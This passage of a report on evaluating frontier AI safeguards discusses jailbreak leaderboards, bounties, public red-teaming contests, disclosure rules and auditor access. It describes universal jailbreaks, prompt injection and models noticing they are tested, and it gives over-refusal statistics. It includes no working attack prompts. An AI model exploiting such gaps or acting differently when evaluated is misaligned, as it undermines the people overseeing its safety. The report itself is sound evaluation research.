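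The money and hours an attack takes don't measure what the attacker gains. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or gave any uplift. A draft rating scheme from the Frontier Model Forum is meant to combine the attacker's effort and gain. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, its four scores measure much the same things as the four axes of Anthropic's CJS draft, and in both schemes the capability that a jailbreak adds limits the final rating. The Forum is still collecting comments and advises against relying on the draft for now.

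### Why FAR.AI calls its standard a floor

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found version of the listed attacks reliably gets forbidden help in the five fields.

Failing the standard reveals a lot about a model, because the attacks are widely accessible and other companies already use defences that stop them. Two models passed, but this reveals much less about them, because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Running those attacks on so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

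FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the result as "not a certificate of safety". It also claims that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested", but the paper reports no universal jailbreak for biology on that model. The $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one field.

### A clean result beside a known jailbreak

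AISI found several universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 Sol shortly before FAR.AI found none. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes repeated rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the safeguards. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks such as developing exploits, and they didn't seem to make the model less capable. This is OpenAI's account of AISI's work, but the company had little reason to exaggerate its own product's failures.

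| | FAR.AI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Time of testing | Week of 13 July 2026, after the model's release | Several rounds before the release |
| Access | The same programming interface that customers use | The safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live feedback from the classifiers |
| Attacks | 1,500, all fixed in advance | Developed over successive rounds |
| Tasks | Requests that the model answers in text | Also long tasks that the model carries out as an agent |
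| Universal cyber jailbreaks | None | Some in every round |

The two results are compatible. FAR.AI tested a later version of the safeguards, after OpenAI had worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported before the release. FAR.AI also used weaker attacks and had no information about which safeguard had stopped them. The published results don't show how much of the difference is due to the fixes and how much to the methods. But AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, which suggests the fixes hadn't removed the underlying weakness.

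Much the same happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. FAR.AI later tested GPT-5.5 and again found nothing.

The clean result is stronger evidence against some kinds of weakness than others. It is strong evidence that Sol is not as vulnerable to common attacks as Grok or Gemini, because the same 1,500 attacks would almost certainly have exposed such a weakness. The results for the two weaker models show that the test can detect it.

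A clean result is weak evidence against a weakness that takes an expert several hours to exploit. Suppose the test would come back clean 95% of the time for a model without such a weakness and 80% of the time for a model with one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so a clean result barely changes the odds. These percentages are illustrative. Sol's result shows that common attacks didn't work in the week of the test, but skilled attackers might still have succeeded.

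Testers also set different thresholds for calling a jailbreak "universal". FAR.AI requires success on 75% of the requests in a field. OpenAI's private red-teamers start from a looser rule that an attack must produce forbidden output on multiple examples. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search completed 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark before the company added further safeguards. That rate is far below FAR.AI's threshold, but an attacker might still find such a jailbreak useful.

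### The chance of a break per attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers many more models, including 54 in its tests of chemical and biological misuse. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, gathers attacks through public competitions and keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. For these two fields it publishes the chance that an attack breaks the safeguards within one attempt. The newest figures are from November 2026:

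| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Readers need to check the number of attempts behind each percentage. The tracker also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays a TechCrunch article, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. GPT-6.2 Sol's figure for chemical misuse is also 2.3%, but for a single attempt. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, Sol's figure would be 29% over 15 attempts, and Argon's would be 0.16% for one. The tests involve different attacks, so these figures don't rank the two models.

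Real attempts aren't independent, so the 29% is only a rough guide. The same article reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Measuring only one attempt therefore makes a model look safer than it would be against someone persistent.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on earlier Claude and GPT models, which is compatible with a break rate of a few percent. An attack that works on 3% of requests would succeed on 4 of the first 8 less than once in 10,000 tries, so it would almost never pass the first stage of FAR.AI's filter. Gray Swan's percentage includes such occasional breaks but doesn't show whether the same attack would work again. An occasional break may be enough for someone who needs one dangerous answer, but someone who needs help for several weeks would want a universal jailbreak.

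Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is also developing benchmarks with Nvidia, but the tracker still shows Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as the most vulnerable model in the prompt injection test, at 94.3%.

### Tests that other people can repeat

Results are hard to compare when every tester chooses different attacks. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models.

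MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has tried to provide one for jailbreaks. The early version 0.5 benchmark uses a measure called the Resilience Gap. Testers run each system with and without an attack and calculate how much worse it does under attack. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents this as the first industry-standard method of its kind.

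The gap between a model's safety scores in normal use and under attack separates the effect of the attack from the weaknesses the model already had, but readers also need the starting score. If one model handles 99% of harmful requests safely in normal use and 89% under attack, while another falls from 60% to 55%, the second has the smaller gap but is far less safe.

MLCommons later published a method for building such tests. It sorts attacks by how they work, with each attack in exactly one category. Testers then generate the attacks by documented steps, so that another laboratory can produce the same set. MLCommons also recommends checking the grader separately on each family of attacks, because a good average can hide a family that the grader consistently misjudges. FAR.AI reported its grader's errors by field and by model, but it didn't balance its hand-labelled sample by attack technique,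 so it could have missed a technique that its grader consistently misjudged.

When everyone can generate a test's attacks, the test is easier to repeat, but developers can train their models to resist those attacks and do well without making the models safer against others. Attackers can also use the published methods. Gray Swan avoids the first problem by keeping its items private, and FAR.AI shares its unredacted report only with governments, developers and established researchers. In both cases, most readers have to trust the testers. MLCommons' method also covers only single-message attacks, which makes the results easier to reproduce but excludes attackers who learn from a refusal.

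### Counting refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused every request would come first on FAR.AI's leaderboard, even though it would be useless. Tests therefore also need harmless requests, to measure over-refusal, the tendency to refuse requests that a model should answer.

FORTRESS, a test from Scale Labs, gives each model two scores. The Average Risk Score measures how readily it produces potentially harmful content, and the Over-Refusal Score measures how often it refuses benign requests. Lower is better on both. A model with a low risk score and a high over-refusal score is cautious but may have trouble telling harmful requests from benign ones. Scale Labs ranks models by the risk score and puts the over-refusal score in brackets, so a reader who looks only at the ranking could mistake excessive caution for good judgment.

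Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines both sides in one number. It draws on four public tests and a fifth that the company built to check whether refusals hold under common attacks. Two models can get the same score by making opposite mistakes.

OpenAI's own biology tests show why the two sides need separate figures:

| Model | Safe answers to severe requests | Safe answers to dual-use requests | Benign requests not wrongly refused |
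|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 does best of the three in the first two columns, but it wrongly refused 30% of the benign requests, against 1% for Sol. Someone who saw only the results for harmful requests would conclude that the models had become less safe, and would miss that OpenAI had traded a little safety for a large gain in usefulness.

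These figures describe the models without their classifiers and monitors. OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards around Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that this causes friction for harmless users. A test of the model alone would not detect that change.

Refusals can also hurt people who are defending themselves. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face was trying to analyse an attack on its own systems. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the company ran into the guardrails of US frontier models and turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. A test that sends only forbidden requests misses such cases. The refusals also didn't stop the analysis, because Hugging Face could switch to another model, and an attacker could do the same.

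### What the answers leave out

FAR.AI tested each model through its programming interface (API) and scored the text that came back. The scores may not apply to the developer's own app, where saved memory, the user's files and different safeguards can change the answer.

A model's name may not show which version a tester used. In August 2026, OpenAI announced and released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna under the same names, while ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, continued to run the July versions. Two people who tested GPT-5.6 Sol that month could therefore have used different models. Test results also go out of date quickly. By September, OpenAI was claiming that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly harder to jailbreak than Sol.

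Fallback causes a related problem in apps. If a tester asks Fable a forbidden question and an Opus model replies, the score for "Fable" is partly a score for Opus. Opus's answer belongs in a test of what users can get from the product, but not in a test of what Fable itself will write.

Tests that score only the answer can make a system with offline monitoring look weaker than it is. A grader that reads one answer counts the attack as a success even if the company closes the account an hour later and the attacker never gets the next step.

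Account monitoring can also distort a test in the other direction, making the model score better than it should. If the company tightens its settings for an account that sends thousands of attacks, the remaining attacks face tougher safeguards than a new user would. Spreading the attacks over many accounts would reduce this effect but also remove some of the monitoring that a real attacker faces.

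A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in a test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions that the lower figure may mean only that the awareness has become harder to see. In one of Apollo's tests, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. Apollo tested for deception and sabotage, not jailbreaks, so the percentages don't show how often a model suspects a test like FAR.AI's. A tester who sees only the final answer can't check whether the model suspected a test.

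### Detecting a substituted model

A provider might also serve a different model from the one it names, such as a compressed version that is cheaper to run. Testers can look for this by comparing the statistical pattern of the answers with that of a trusted copy of the named model.

Suppose a tester asks the trusted copy 100 times to name an animal, and it answers "fox" 60 times, while the provider's service answers "fox" 35 times in 100. If both were the same model with the same settings, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4 times in 10,000. A tester who uses many such prompts can detect smaller differences, but will also get more false alarms unless they correct for the number of prompts.

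A clear difference shows that something has changed, but not what. The provider might have substituted another model, changed hidden instructions, or adjusted the amount of randomness in the answers. None of these changes necessarily weakens the safeguards.

For a model with public weights, the tester can run a trusted copy privately. Outsiders have no such copy of Claude or GPT. They can compare this month's answers with last month's, which may reveal a change. But this can't show that the original answers came from the model the company named. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the model it named.

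The method is even less useful for detecting changes to classifiers. A company can replace the classifier around a model without altering how the model answers harmless questions, so the "fox" count would stay the same. To detect the change, a tester would have to repeat the forbidden requests, along with harmless ones close to the boundary. Even then, the results would show only that the system's behaviour had changed, and the tester would need the company's records to find out which part had caused it.

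## Public red-teaming, bounties and the reporting of flaws

Unlike FAR.AI's fixed attacks, people can change their approach after a refusal. Developers and testing companies therefore invite outsiders to attack a system and pay those who succeed. A bounty pays for findings that meet a set rule, and a contest offers prizes over a few days or weeks. In both, the organiser chooses what people attack, who may enter, what counts as success, who judges it, how much to pay and when to stop. Each choice affects what we can conclude if nobody succeeds.

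### A bounty that nobody won

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic bounty in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nobody succeeded. A universal jailbreak here meant a single technique that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Two classifiers guarded the model, one checking the user's input and the other scoring the answer as the model wrote it. To train such classifiers, Anthropic writes rules about permitted and forbidden content and has a model generate examples of both.

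The target was an unusually strict prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Its resistance to attack doesn't show that a usable product would have resisted too.

Anthropic chose 405 of 800 applicants and counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. They included academics, experienced red-teamers and motivated beginners. The result shows only what this group could do, and someone outside it might have succeeded.

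To count as a success, a jailbreak had to work on all ten questions, and each answer had to get at least half the average score for detail of answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports met this standard, but nine passed on more than six questions. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed by the all-or-nothing goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic chose the goal because, it said, a novice needs reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of a complex process. That justifies paying the most for universal jailbreaks, but it doesn't justify ignoring partial ones.

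Only four reports got past the safeguards on the hardest question, compared with more than thirty on the easiest, so someone might have won with a different set of ten questions.

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then found that a programming error had let participants receive up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. It didn't count the report as a successful jailbreak, because the classifier had worked. That is fair if the claim concerns the classifier, but a user of the product would still have received the forbidden text.

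An AI grader scored the answers against a list of key points drawn from unguarded answers. According to Sharma and colleagues, the best reports mostly exploited this scoring, and many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied. Participants also learned which of their answers had passed and could try once more, whereas a real attacker without expert knowledge couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

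The reward rose with the number of questions the model answered, to a maximum of $15,000, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. An answer needed only half the full detail to earn the money, so participants had no financial reason to seek more detail.

They spent an estimated 4,700 hours, based on usage logs, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. No one found a universal jailbreak in that time, so by the rule of three, finding one takes at least about 1,600 hours of such effort on average, at 95% confidence. This estimate treats all hours as equal, though an expert's hundredth hour is probably far more productive than a beginner's first.

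### The public test of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic then let the public attack a system with the new classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that shares its title with the paper, reports the results. The test had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. The post's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count apparently leaves out anyone who tried but didn't pass it.

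Nobody passed all eight levels of Anthropic's test in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. If Anthropic had planned a five-day test, it could have announced that nobody had succeeded.

The number of successes is also a matter of judgment, and a reader could defend a count of one, two or four. Anthropic judged that one of the four winners, a team of two people, had found a universal jailbreak. It called a second jailbreak borderline, partly because the method needed substantial changes for some questions, and decided that the other two weren't universal. The four winners received $55,000 in total, although Anthropic had offered no prize money until the third day.

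The automated grader refused to grade about 10% of the submissions for one question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. The company regraded the work of the two people who had stopped one level short of the end, where a mistake would have mattered most.

Attackers had two advantages they wouldn't have in real life. They learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a live service, Anthropic could have monitored accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fixed the weaknesses attackers found.

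Anthropic has since rebuilt the system, as Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Like OpenAI's safeguards for Astra, the new version has a first check that uses little compute, a second that uses more, and classifiers that read the model's activations. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight test questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

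| | Invited bounty | Public test | Later system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated hours | About 4,700 | About 3,700 | More than 1,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The table could suggest that the classifiers held, then broke, then recovered, but the numbers are too small to support this. If people find a universal jailbreak once every *T* hours on average, and all hours are alike, the chance that they find none in *t* hours is

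e^(−*t*/*T*)

If *T* is 3,700 hours, as in the public test, the chance of finding none is 28% in 4,700 hours and 63% in 1,700 hours, so neither clean result would be surprising even if all three systems were equally hard to break. The later red-teamers may have been more skilled, in which case their hours count for more.

The improvement in usability is much clearer. By Anthropic's own measurements, the new system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype, and one of its components used alone would have cost forty times as much to run. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI have also attacked various versions.

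### Contests on the Arena

Gray Swan runs public contests on a website called the Arena, where participants attack AI models for prize money. It says it has held 19 contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and over $1 million in prizes.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a red-teaming contest sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers. In two main waves over two weeks, participants tried to trigger 37 kinds of harmful behaviour in 13 models, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim, so the contest tested different safeguards from those against misuse.

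The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, which kept famous models from attracting most of the attacks. They also switched off extended reasoning in most models that had it, to compare them fairly with models that lacked it. A customer who uses one of these models with reasoning on is therefore using a somewhat different system from the one in the contest.

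The format is now used regularly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan built its prompt injection arena with the British and American institutes and several developers, and held six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Repeated rounds can show whether newer models resist attacks better, provided readers take into account that attackers also improve.

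Gray Swan's newest contest, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. The company's tracker lists totals that appear to be for this contest: 4,508 participants, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of attempts. But each message a participant sends counts as an attempt, so a conversation of thirty messages that ends in a break counts as one success in thirty.

The share of participants who broke at least one model was much higher, at about 26% (1,179 people). They averaged 133 breaks each, presumably because people reuse an attack that works. Most participants never succeeded, although the average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. Neither 2.8% nor 26% is the chance that an ordinary user gets a harmful answer.

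Comparing the models is more informative, since they all faced the same crowd. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, failing on 0.3% of attempts, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, failing on 11.4%. Participants may have given up early on the hardest models, which would distort the rates but is unlikely to explain a nearly fortyfold difference.

The attacks also remain useful after a contest ends. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier challenge on AI agents whose organisers kept adding participants' attacks to open benchmarks, so an attack found by one person became a test for many models.

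### The bounties for biology

OpenAI and Anthropic both run standing bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology. OpenAI made its programme permanent in July 2026 and doubled the top reward (OpenAI, 2026). *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the rules of Anthropic's bounty, which pays more than the $25,000 maximum from an earlier round (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

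| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | GPT-5.6 and later frontier models | The classifiers on its most advanced current model |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak |
| Admission | Application with name, affiliation and experience | Application, then an invitation through the bounty platform HackerOne |
| Confidentiality | Non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | NDA that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has fixed |

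Anthropic gives participants free access to a copy of its newest model with the live classifiers, so they attack something close to what customers use. The company also wants to know whether its monitoring detects them, which participants can't see.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set ten questions and offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak prompt that got the model to answer all of them, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set five questions, and one prompt had to get all five answered from a new chat without setting off moderation. If a prompt had an independent 80% chance on each question, it would succeed on all ten 11% of the time and on all five 33% of the time, so the newer test was easier to win in this respect. It also covered less of what OpenAI sells. According to heise online's *OpenAI launches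 bug bounty program for biosafety*, participants could attack GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding tool.

OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic's rules don't give the number of entrants or successes. Participants can't disclose it either, because the GPT-5.5 terms put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under the NDA, and Anthropic's participants may reveal only that the programme exists and that they are in it. If someone won the top prize, the public would hear about it only if the company chose to announce it. A lack of news about a jailbreak is therefore almost no evidence that nobody has found one.

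### Who can report a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) criticise this system in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, and FAR.AI tests models for some of those developers, so they know the process well and also have an interest in changing it.

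Their first complaint is that many developers give people nowhere to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta leave jailbreaks out of their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted answers about chemical weapons, and got only an automated reply. Google's users can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a legal form, but neither option lets them describe a jailbreak method or guarantees a response. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve reporting systems for *FLARE-AI* and found that Google's programme does cover three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, but sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere.

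According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google's reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and disclosure programmes are unsuited to this. Google has a point. A software company can often fix a reported bug completely, but a jailbreak is usually one example of a broader weakness, as the UK institute's repeated successes against GPT-5.6 Sol suggest.

A single report may achieve only so much, but a developer can still learn from it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, and Amazon's report led Anthropic to train a new classifier within three weeks. Even a developer that needs a year to fix a weakness is better off knowing about it. The critics are right on this point, and a monitored inbox with a human reply would already be an improvement.

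They also suggest that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from acknowledging reports, because a written record could help prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who have warned of this incentive, and they note that OpenAI supported a bill to limit liability, though it has since withdrawn that support. This makes the motive plausible, but it isn't evidence that any company ignored a report because of it.

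### What they may say afterwards

The critics' second complaint is about the NDAs. Under the older practice for software flaws, the finder kept quiet for a few months while the company prepared a fix, and could then publish. Neither bounty sets a date after which participants may speak. It is also unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak in one company's model may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

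Developers have a strong reason to keep the content itself secret. A working jailbreak lets anyone who reads it get past the safeguards until the company fixes it, and dangerous biological instructions remain dangerous after the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They want researchers to be free to describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to tell governments and other affected developers.

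That seems the right place to draw the line. A statement such as "one participant found a universal jailbreak in May, and the company fixed it in June" gives an attacker very little, and Anthropic published more than that about its own test in 2025. The present terms keep such facts private unless the company agrees to release them. Developers have one private way to warn each other, an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum brokered, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much developers use it.

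Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 shows that looser terms are possible. Anyone can submit without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing. The critics think Anthropic opened it because of government pressure after the Fable dispute, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous. The timing is consistent with this, but biology may also need tighter rules because nobody can patch a pathogen the way a program's owner can patch a flaw that a model has exposed.

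The third complaint is that developers grade the findings themselves, often by rubrics that nobody outside can read. Anthropic, for example, decides rewards at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric. A company that advertises how well its models resist attack has a reason to grade findings low, while participants want high grades because they bring more money and prestige. A participant who disagrees with a grade has no independent body to appeal to.

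Some of the rubric has to stay secret. In the bounty that Sharma and colleagues describe, the rubrics listed the key points of answers from an unguarded model, and publishing such a list for a dangerous question would reveal much of the answer. But a developer could publish the general standard that separates a serious finding from a minor one, as Anthropic and its partners have begun to do with their draft scale for cyber jailbreaks. It could also let an outside expert check disputed cases under the same NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an appeal of this kind, with published totals showing how often the company overrules the expert.

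In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected developer and publish figures such as how long each company takes to fix a flaw. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for software since 1988.

### Testing without permission

People who test a commercial model without an invitation usually break its rules because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, developers' usage policies forbid probing for harmful output. A company could close the tester's account and might, in principle, take legal action. Accepted bounty participants have permission, though they may use Anthropic's free copy of its model only for authorised red-teaming.

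In software security, many companies deal with this problem through a safe harbour, a promise to protect people who look for flaws in good faith and report them responsibly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that existing promises may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude these from their standard security channels. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* lists the lack of legal protection among the main obstacles to outside testing, and recommends that AI developers adopt safe harbours and programmes for receiving reports. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bounty programmes for other companies, support the idea and would probably gain business from it.

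A safe harbour would mainly help careful testers, who may otherwise avoid the work or keep quiet about what they find. It would do little to deter or help criminals, as long as it covers only testing that follows published rules. A developer can't easily tell researchers from attackers during testing, because both may send identical prompts and the researcher's report arrives only afterwards. The developer might therefore keep its automatic blocks for everyone and reverse a ban once a tester has come forward.

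A developer's promise also can't make illegal material legal. Sexual images of children are the clearest case, because possessing them can be a crime whatever the purpose.

FLARE-AI, a tool built by Longpre and colleagues, is designed to get flaw reports to the right people. Of the twelve existing systems they compared, only three let the reporter stay anonymous and eight shared reports with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most asked only for the model's name or left further details to a free-text box, though developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the product and the user's location to fix a flaw.

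A FLARE-AI report starts with a few questions about the type of problem, and the answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required. If the report concerns sexual images of children, the tool does not accept the material and directs the reporter to the authorities. Otherwise it produces a standard machine-readable file, which the reporter can download or send to the developers, coordinators and databases they choose.

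One of those routes leads to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to handle reports of software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts review the report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a public identification number and publish a note about it. This would provide some of what the critics want from a clearing house, including a recipient for reports other than the model's owner.

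FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026, and it delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Developers can also decline to act on the reports they receive. The tool allows anonymous reports, but a developer might still find the tester's account by searching its own logs for the prompts in the report.

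### From contest results to real users

Suppose an expert in a contest takes forty hours to find a universal jailbreak. Real users might never exploit it if nobody else looks for it, but thousands might use it within a day if the expert posts it on social media. The safeguards are equally weak in both cases, and the contest result is the same.

A contest can also miss flaws that affect many ordinary users. A common way of asking one question might get a forbidden answer every time, and users who have never heard of jailbreaks could receive that answer every day. Participants in a bounty for universal jailbreaks have little reason to report that wording, and may never try it, because it works on only one question and they are looking for a method that works on many.

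The OpenAI system card for GPT-6 Astra states that error rates on deliberately difficult conversations don't represent average traffic, and the same is true of contest results.

Public red-teaming is good at showing that safeguards have gaps but poor at estimating how often real users get past the safeguards, because that depends on what people ask, how persistent they are and which jailbreaks are circulating.

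## Tests by outside experts who are given inside access

Even contest participants who find a gap in the safeguards work almost entirely from the model's answers. A smaller group of outside experts, mainly at government institutes and non-profits, gets inside access. A developer might show them a classifier's scores, switch off some safeguards for them, or let them read the policy that separates permitted requests from forbidden ones. The kind of access they get determines what they can establish.

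### Three kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access an auditor can have. Black-box access is what ordinary users have. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model itself, including its weights and activations, and train it further. Many levels of access fall between these two. An auditor might, for example, see the probability that the model gave to each possible next word, but not the weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model, such as documentation, code, training data, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests.

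A tester who has the weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would alter the answer, and use this to search for jailbreaks that guessing would probably miss. The tester can also fine-tune the model (train it a little more on a few new examples) to find out whether it still contains information that it refuses to give. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an October 2026 study of this kind on protein models with public weights. In that study, filtering the training data was an effective safeguard, but it may not survive fine-tuning. Testers couldn't have learned this from the unmodified models' answers.

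An outsider with only black-box access can't test parts of a system, such as a filter, on their own, because every answer comes from the model and the filters together.

These kinds of access differ in how much they help testers judge whether an answer was permitted, came from a safeguard gap or was an unnoticed slip. Neither black-box nor white-box access can show whether the developer permitted the fourth paragraph on bird flu, because neither reveals the company's rules. For that, testers need outside-the-box access to the detailed content policy, and the policy has to be clear on the point.

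If the policy forbids the paragraph, access to the classifier can help the tester distinguish a gap in the safeguards from a one-off slip. The tester could run 50 rewordings of the question, with their answers, through the classifier. Passing 47 of them would show a gap, while passing only the original would mean the paragraph was probably a slip. The tester would also need the account's review records to learn whether anybody flagged the conversation later.

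### What evaluators get in practice

Developers now give some evaluators more than black-box access, but there is no common standard for that access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels so that evaluators and companies can describe what access a test involved. Each level includes everything in the one before.

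| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers, written reasoning, a version without refusal training, and classifiers that the tester can switch on and off | The system's standing instructions, a list of its safeguards and figures on how well its filters perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities and the classifiers' responses to each prompt and answer | Detailed descriptions of the company's own test methods | At least 20 business days |
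| AL3 | Activations and the classifiers themselves | Full internal test reports and the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues label AL1 "black-box", though it offers far more than a customer or a bounty participant normally gets. A tester at this level can repeat a refused request with the classifiers off and see whether the model itself refuses. AL2 adds the classifiers' responses, which show whether an answer passed without a flag. Two published reports could both use the term "black-box" for tests that differed in whether testers could turn off the classifiers and see their responses.

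Time matters as much as access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers mostly find obvious weaknesses, because they can't design new methods or rerun tests that failed.

Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now. They report that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. They based the access levels on public information, so some companies may privately give more access. They also designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. Safeguard testers may need a different mix of access, with the detailed content policy as a high priority.

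### A procedure for judging safeguards

Access alone doesn't tell testers what to do with it. In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out a procedure in five steps, written mainly for developers:

1. State the requirements. The developer turns a rule for users, such as "no malicious cyberattacks", into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent them. It also names the attackers it has in mind and the assumptions it makes.
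2. Set out a plan. System safeguards stop people who can use the model from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep attackers from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep both working over time.
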